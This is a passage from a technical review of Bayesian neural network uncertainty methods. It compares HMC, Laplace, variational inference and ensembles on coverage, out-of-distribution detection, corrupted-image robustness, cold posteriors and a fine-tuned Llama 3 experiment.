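But the refit is what lets the interval widen where data are sparse. If the noise is constant, the extra point adds the same curvature, under the usual approximation, whatever its outcome. The shortcut's normalized distribution is then just the noise around a single network's prediction. In the invented regression from earlier, its 90% interval beyond the data would reach 0.49 either side of the prediction instead of 1.10.

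Rodemann and colleagues found that both versions closely matched the exact answer in textbook models with 20 to 100,000 observations. That test could hardly expose this problem, because even with 20 observations, uncertainty about an estimated mean adds only about 5% to the predictive variance.

The earlier sine-curve comparison, in which the network also predicts the noise level, included both versions. The table gives coverage at each stated level, using the full curvature matrix for methods that need one.

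| Method | 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With refitting | 92% | 88% | 76% | 56% |
| Shortcut | 76% | 68% | 60% | 56% |
| Standard Laplace | 100% | 100% | 92% | 68% |
| MFVI | 100% | 100% | 96% | 80% |
| Flexible variational method | 92% | 92% | 80% | 64% |
| HMC | 88% | 88% | 76% | 68% |

With refitting, the method was at least as close to the stated coverage as HMC and the flexible variational method at every level. However, every coverage figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests there were only 25 test points. If so, 88% and 92% differ by one test point, and the ranking of the better methods is unreliable. The shortcut's 68% coverage at the 90% level is too low to be due to chance.

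On eight real datasets, the shortcut was compared only with the standard Laplace approximation, and it had the better negative log-likelihood on seven. The standard method was a weak baseline on those seven. It scored between 0.92 and 1.06, about what one would expect if its noise level stayed near 1 on standardized outcomes. On the eighth dataset, blood tests from a study of liver disorders, the shortcut's 95% intervals covered 49% of cases, or 74% after refitting, compared with 91% for the standard Laplace approximation.

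## Whether the uncertainty shows when a model is wrong

A more accurate approximation of the posterior makes it easier to tell which of a network's answers to distrust in some tests and harder in others. On CIFAR-10, HMC was slightly better than a deep ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images but much worse at classifying corrupted ones.

### Scoring a warning

In *out-of-distribution detection*, the network is tested on a mixture of familiar images, from the same source as its training data, and unfamiliar ones. Each image gets a confidence score, often the probability of the most likely class. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so a network whose probabilities are all far too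 high can still have an AUC of 1.

A *corruption* test adds noise, blur or fog to the test images and keeps their labels. It measures accuracy and calibration error. A good network loses little accuracy, and its confidence falls by about as much as its accuracy does.

In *selective prediction*, the network answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and it is judged by its error rate on the cases it answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If the 800 most confident answers include only 20 of the errors, refusing the other 200 cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.5%. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the rate would stay at about 10%. Papers on selective prediction call the share of answered cases "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of an interval.

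### Unfamiliar photographs

Izmailov and colleagues tested how well their HMC draws for the CIFAR-10 classifier detect unfamiliar images. These images came from CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in a hundred other classes, and from SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers. The table gives the AUC.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
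| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis detector | 0.882 | 0.991 |

ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector are specialized methods that work with an ordinary trained network. ODIN rescales the network's outputs and slightly alters the input to separate the two groups. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the network's internal features for an image are from those typical of each class.

HMC's AUC on CIFAR-100 is 0.004 higher than the ensemble's. With 10,000 images of each kind, the standard error of each AUC is about 0.003, so the difference may be chance. HMC's lead on SVHN is real but small compared with the specialized detectors' advantage. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images would catch about 51% of the house numbers at an AUC of 0.881 and about 95% at 0.991.

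Class probabilities measure unfamiliarity only indirectly. They describe which of ten classes fits best, and every draw may agree that some house number looks most like a truck. HMC's score was also the confidence of its averaged prediction, which does not isolate the disagreement between draws. Gillis and Trappenberg, who use the deep ensemble as their gold standard, find that networks designed to measure distance from the training data are in the top tier at detecting unfamiliar inputs and need only a single pass.

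### Damaged photographs

The corruption test used CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images damaged in various ways at five intensities. The table shows averages over 16 corruptions and all intensities. The last column gives the total variation from HMC on the damaged images. In the HMC row, this is the total variation between one chain and the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, damaged images | Total variation from HMC, damaged images |
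|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.133 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 76.4% | 0.194 |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 78.2% | 0.203 |
| Preconditioned cyclical SGHMC | 87.5% | 73.4% | 0.205 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.220 |
| MFVI | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.245 |
| Single trained network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.334 |

On corrupted images, HMC lost 18.7 percentage points of accuracy, the ensemble 11.5 and SGLD 10.5. HMC was six points more accurate than a single trained network on ordinary images, but no better on corrupted ones and worse at the highest corruption intensities. Its calibration error was lower than other methods' on some corruptions and higher on others, so its confidence did not reliably fall with its accuracy.

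Izmailov and colleagues suggest that when Bayesian methods improve results on corrupted data, it may be a sign that they approximate the posterior poorly. The table supports this only in part. HMC was the least accurate, and the two cyclical samplers did worse than the simpler ones. But the single network and MFVI, which were furthest from HMC, also did worse than SGLD, so distance from HMC alone does not make a method robust.

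The HMC chains also agreed less often on damaged images. A single chain of 240 draws chose the same class as the other two chains combined (480 draws) on 94.0% of ordinary images but on 86.0% of damaged ones.

Individual draws did worst. When Izmailov and colleagues added heavy noise to the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ordinarily trained network still classified nearly 60% correctly, while a single HMC draw classified about 20% correctly. Averaging draws makes up for the weakness of single draws on clean images, but on these noisy images the average was still less accurate than the ordinary network.

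### Weights that the training data never constrain

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explained these failures. *Covariate shift* means that the inputs change between training and use while the correct answer for each input stays the same.

In MNIST, the simplest example of the problem, the corner pixels are black, with value zero, in every training image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it never affects the fit. If the prior treats the weights as independent, this weight's posterior is the same as its prior, and every HMC draw gives it a random value from the prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes the same weight to zero, because only the penalty affects it.

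The two networks behave alike as long as the corners stay black. When the corners contain noise, the random weights on those pixels affect the hidden units of the sampled network, while the trained network still ignores the corners. If 100 corner pixels receive noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, the input to a hidden unit shifts by a random amount that differs from draw to draw and has a standard deviation of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$.

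Averaging over many draws doesn't remove the effect, because the network is not linear. A ReLU unit that receives −1 for a clean image outputs zero. If the noise adds a normally distributed shift with a standard deviation of 1, the unit's average output across draws rises to 0.08, and that of a unit that received 0 rises to 0.40. In a model that is linear in its weights, the shifts would cancel, so the average prediction would equal that of the single best-fitting model.

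The same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant in the training data. Suppose that $\sum_i c_i x_i = c_0$ for every training input. A hidden unit receives $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Adding $t c_i$ to each weight and subtracting $t c_0$ from the bias changes this value by

$$t\Big(\sum_i c_i x_i - c_0\Big) = 0,$$

so the training data contain no information about $t$. With independent Gaussian priors of equal width on the weights and the bias, the posterior in this direction is the prior. A test input that breaks the rule by an amount $\delta$ shifts the unit by $t\delta$, with a different random $t$ in each draw. For example, two inputs might be the shares of two ingredients and always add up to one. If a faulty sensor reports shares that add up to 1.3, the prediction depends on a quantity that the network had no chance to learn.

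Convolutional networks process small patches, so for them the constant combinations are of pixels within a patch. Measurements matched the theory for both kinds of network. Along directions in which the MNIST images hardly vary, the HMC weights had almost exactly their prior distribution, while the trained weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 least variable directions hurt HMC's accuracy but barely affected the trained network. Noise along the 50 most variable directions hurt both about equally.

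The theory also explains which kinds of image damage reduce accuracy most. Noise breaks constant relationships between pixels, while rotation and shear tend to preserve them, and HMC handled rotation, shear and similar changes best. At the highest level of pixelation, the CIFAR-10 network from the long HMC run got 44% of images right, against 69% for an ordinarily trained network. A deep ensemble is robust to this kind of shift because ordinary training with the penalty sets each member's unconstrained weights to zero, not because the ensemble represents uncertainty about them.

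The experiments in the follow-up paper used small networks, and each HMC run was a single chain with 90 retained iterations. Longer runs might have improved some scores, but they would not have removed the problem, because the argument about constant directions applies to the exact posterior.

### Changing the prior instead of the sampler

The posterior is correct given its prior, because the training data leave the corner weights undetermined. But few people would defend that prior, under which a corner pixel could matter as much as a central one.

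Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues therefore replaced the prior on the first-layer weights. The new prior has covariance $\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $\sigma_i^2$, the prior variance of the weights is $\alpha\sigma_i^2 + \epsilon$. In directions where the inputs never vary, the prior keeps the weights close to zero, as ordinary training does. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

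With this prior, HMC became competitive with a deep ensemble on damaged MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, with the largest gains on noise. It still did worse than a single trained network on images with altered contrast. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the prior helped little until the researchers also constrained the sum of the weights. Heavy-tailed priors, which other work had recommended, did not help with distribution shift.

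### Cold posteriors

The corruption results are one reason to doubt that the exact posterior is the right target. An older reason comes from ordinary test images. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from sharpened versions of the posterior,

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T},$$

where $T$ is a *temperature*. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a temperature below 1 gives a "cold" one. Setting $T = 0.1$ has the same effect as including every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. As $T$ approaches zero, the draws gather at the best-fitting weights, and independent chains turn into an ordinary deep ensemble.

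With SG-MCMC on a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, temperatures $T$ below 0.1 clearly improved both accuracy and log loss. Even $T = 0.0001$ beat $T = 1$, which was worse than a single trained network. For a network that classified film reviews, the best temperatures were roughly 0.01 to 0.2. Earlier papers reporting good results had often used cold posteriors, in one case because of a programming mistake. These findings raise the question of what use more accurate approximations would be if the exact posterior predicts poorly.

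Cooling makes intervals much narrower. If the posterior of the network's output is normal, a temperature $T$ multiplies its standard deviation by about $\sqrt{T}$. At $T = 0.1$, the 90% function interval shrinks to 32% of its width and contains only 40% of the original posterior probability. Such a sampler predicts better but loses most of the reported uncertainty.

### The role of data augmentation

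Izmailov and colleagues found no such effect with HMC. At $T = 1$, their CIFAR-10 and film-review networks beat single trained networks and deep ensembles. They also ran HMC on the film reviews at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, taking 40 draws at each. Accuracy and log predictive density were best at $T = 1$, though colder posteriors had a slightly lower calibration error.

To find the cause of the disagreement, they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation, and with two kinds of normalization.

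| Set-up | Accuracy at $T=1$ | Accuracy at $T=0.1$ | NLL at $T=1$ | NLL at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response normalization, augmentation | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch normalization, no augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response normalization, no augmentation | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

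Cooling helped with augmentation and hurt without it, whichever normalization was used. This is probably because the usual code trains the network on many altered versions of each image but averages their log-likelihoods, so the network has to fit all the versions while the likelihood counts them as one image. According to a review of the dispute in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024), this softens the likelihood and makes the network underfit. A temperature below 1 partly corrects for this by sharpening the likelihood.

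Augmentation explains much of the effect, but the effect still matters in practice. The best result in the table combines augmentation with a cold posterior, so it makes sense to cool the posterior when using this sampler for accurate predictions.

Errors in the approximation seem to contribute too. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, tested several methods on the same film-review network. Cooling greatly improved the Gaussian approximations, Laplace and variational inference, but improved SG-MCMC only very slightly. A plausible reason is that a crude Gaussian puts probability on weights that fit badly, and cooling pulls the draws back towards weights that fit well. SG-MCMC has the same problem to a lesser degree, because its steps and noisy gradients tend to spread the draws too widely.

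### Clean labels and confident priors

In other explanations, the model is at fault. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argued that the usual priors imply far noisier labels than datasets such as CIFAR-10 contain. A person who relabelled the training images would change very few labels, and a cold posterior may reflect this low noise better than the ordinary posterior does.

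Laurence Aitchison made a related argument about how people build such datasets. If an image enters the dataset only when three labellers independently agree, the probability that they agree on a label is the cube of the probability that one labeller chooses it, which is the same as setting $T = 1/3$ in the likelihood. However, the long HMC run showed no cold-posterior effect on CIFAR-10, which was just as carefully curated, and this is evidence against curation being the full explanation.

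Marek and colleagues also describe evidence that augmentation does not fully explain the effect. In one study, the effect persisted under a more principled treatment of augmentation. In another, it grew stronger as the training set shrank, which suggests that the prior plays a role, since it has more influence when there is less data.

Regression models have a noise level that one can set or learn, but the usual likelihood for classification has no such parameter. A wider Gaussian prior does not make up for this. When Marek and colleagues varied the prior's width for a ResNet-20, every posterior at $T = 1$ had low confidence on the training images. Lowering $T$ could raise that confidence to 99%, even under a prior whose draws predicted barely better than guessing.

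They therefore put a prior on the predictions themselves. A Dirichlet prior adds

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha - 1)\log \hat y_k$$

to the log posterior for each training input, where $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. With $\alpha$ below 1, it favours confident predictions. Used directly on a network's weights, this prior has no valid posterior, because its density grows without limit as a probability approaches zero and the weights can grow forever. Marek and colleagues clipped the density at a maximum value. Their clipped prior, at the ordinary temperature of 1, nearly matched a cold posterior.

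The dispute continues. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still describes better predictions from cooling as common and as a possible sign of a misspecified model. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports the effect in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Across five temperatures and 50 random seeds, colder posteriors were associated with better play in a set of simplified Atari games. This is surprising because such a program uses its uncertainty to decide what to explore, and cooling understates that uncertainty.

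The exact posterior is therefore a sensible target only if the model's assumptions are defensible. For a network with softened likelihoods and a prior that expects noisy labels, a perfect sampler would accurately sample the posterior of the wrong model. Cooling can improve the predictions, but it doesn't show which assumption was wrong or fix every failure. In the corruption experiments, a temperature of 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise, hurt on brightened and striped images, and made little difference on average.

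### Ten draws of a fine-tuned language model

Duffield and colleagues also tested detection on a language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned its last attention layer, which has 218 million parameters, on science textbooks. They ran ten SGHMC chains in parallel and took one draw from each. They then prompted the model for the last word of 100 scientific statements in English and of the same statements in Samoan, a language missing from the textbooks.

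They scored each statement by its total uncertainty and by its epistemic uncertainty, the part caused by disagreement between the draws. A sentence with many reasonable endings has high total uncertainty even if all the draws agree, so epistemic uncertainty should be the better sign that the model is wrong.

| Method | AUC, total uncertainty | AUC, epistemic uncertainty | Loss on English statements |
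|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | 0.62 | – | 4.68 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.80 | – | 4.20 |
| SGHMC, one chain | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.28 |
| SGHMC, ten parallel chains | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.40 |

*Position* cites the rise from 0.80 to 0.95 as evidence that sampling works at this scale. Part of the rise comes from switching to the epistemic score, which a single fine-tuned model cannot provide. The rise is smaller, from 0.80 to 0.90, when both methods are scored on total uncertainty. The ten chains also predicted the English words slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning did.

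The comparison also lacks an ordinary ensemble of ten fine-tuned models. Duffield and colleagues note that the noise SGHMC adds becomes very small with a lot of data, so a plain ensemble should behave similarly. The result is therefore good evidence for using several separately trained models but weak evidence for sampling the posterior. The experiment also did not test recognizing English statements that the model will complete wrongly, which is much harder than recognizing Samoan.

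The single chain shows most clearly that the sampling method can change a user's decision. Its epistemic score had an AUC of 0.17, far worse than guessing. In 83% of pairs, the draws disagreed more about the English statement than about the Samoan one, so a user who trusted this score would have flagged the wrong language. Duffield and colleagues think the chain stayed in one mode and collected nearly identical weights. A user who looked only at the agreement between its draws would have concluded that the model knew the answer.

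Ten independent draws are enough to detect wrong predictions because detection depends on how inputs rank by uncertainty. If the variance between draws is calculated by dividing by the number of draws, ten draws underestimate it by a tenth on average. This proportion is the same for every input, so the ranking changes only through random error.

### Nearly equal scores, different warnings

In their 2026 physics comparison, Haußmann and colleagues also scored the classifiers trained on two crescents of points by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). It was 0.063 for a single network, 0.060 for an ensemble of ten, 0.057 for an ensemble trained to keep its members different, 0.049 for MFVI and 0.047 for HMC. Scores varied by about 0.008 between random seeds, so MFVI and HMC effectively tied. They conclude that, on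 this problem, doing posterior inference at all mattered more than doing it accurately, but warn that the gap between MFVI and HMC could be large for posteriors with several separate modes.

Yet the choice between MFVI and HMC would affect where a user collects more data. The disagreement between draws at an input also measures how much one expects to learn about the weights from a label there, so people use it to choose which data to collect. A user relying on HMC's uncertainty maps would collect data in the square left out of the training set. MFVI's maps showed the uncertainty there as noise, so the same user would conclude that more data could not help. Neither the Brier score nor the calibration error penalizes this mistake, since both depend only on the averaged probability.

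### Declining to answer with few draws

Neither the CIFAR-10 run nor the physics comparison scored selective prediction, in which a model answers some cases and refers the rest to a person. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of 0.1, the best rule is to answer when the averaged probability of the top class exceeds 0.9. The number of draws affects this decision through the averaged probability. If the model is correctly specified, the decision does not depend on how much of the uncertainty comes from noise in the data and how much from disagreement between draws. Disagreement is useful when someone can collect more data, or when the input may come from outside the range the model describes.

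A fixed confidence threshold requires accurate probabilities, not just an accurate ranking. HMC's average confidence on CIFAR-10 was lower than its accuracy, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject some groups of images that HMC classifies correctly more than 90% of the time. Choosing the threshold on validation data would fix this for ordinary images, but not necessarily for damaged ones.

Averaging only a few draws adds random error, which can push a probability near the threshold to the wrong side. Suppose the exact averaged probability for an image is 0.85, below the threshold of 0.9, so the user should refer it. If the probability has a standard deviation of 0.25 across draws, the average of ten independent draws exceeds 0.9 about 26% of the time, and the average of a hundred does so about 2% of the time. A chain of 1,000 draws with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours is equivalent to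 53 independent draws, and its average exceeds 0.9 about 7% of the time.

These mistakes are frequent but add little to the expected loss. Answering when the exact probability is 0.85 has an expected loss of 0.15 instead of 0.10, so using ten draws adds about 0.013 per image of this kind. The confidence sequences of Denoodt and Hess can be used to identify such borderline cases and take more draws for them.

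A chain stuck in one mode can do more harm. If that mode gives the image a probability of 0.99 and the other modes give it 0.6 on average, the chain's prediction stays confident however long it runs, and the error never shows up as variation between draws. For someone who can use only ten networks, ten from separate starting points are therefore safer than ten draws from one chain for deciding when to refuse to answer.
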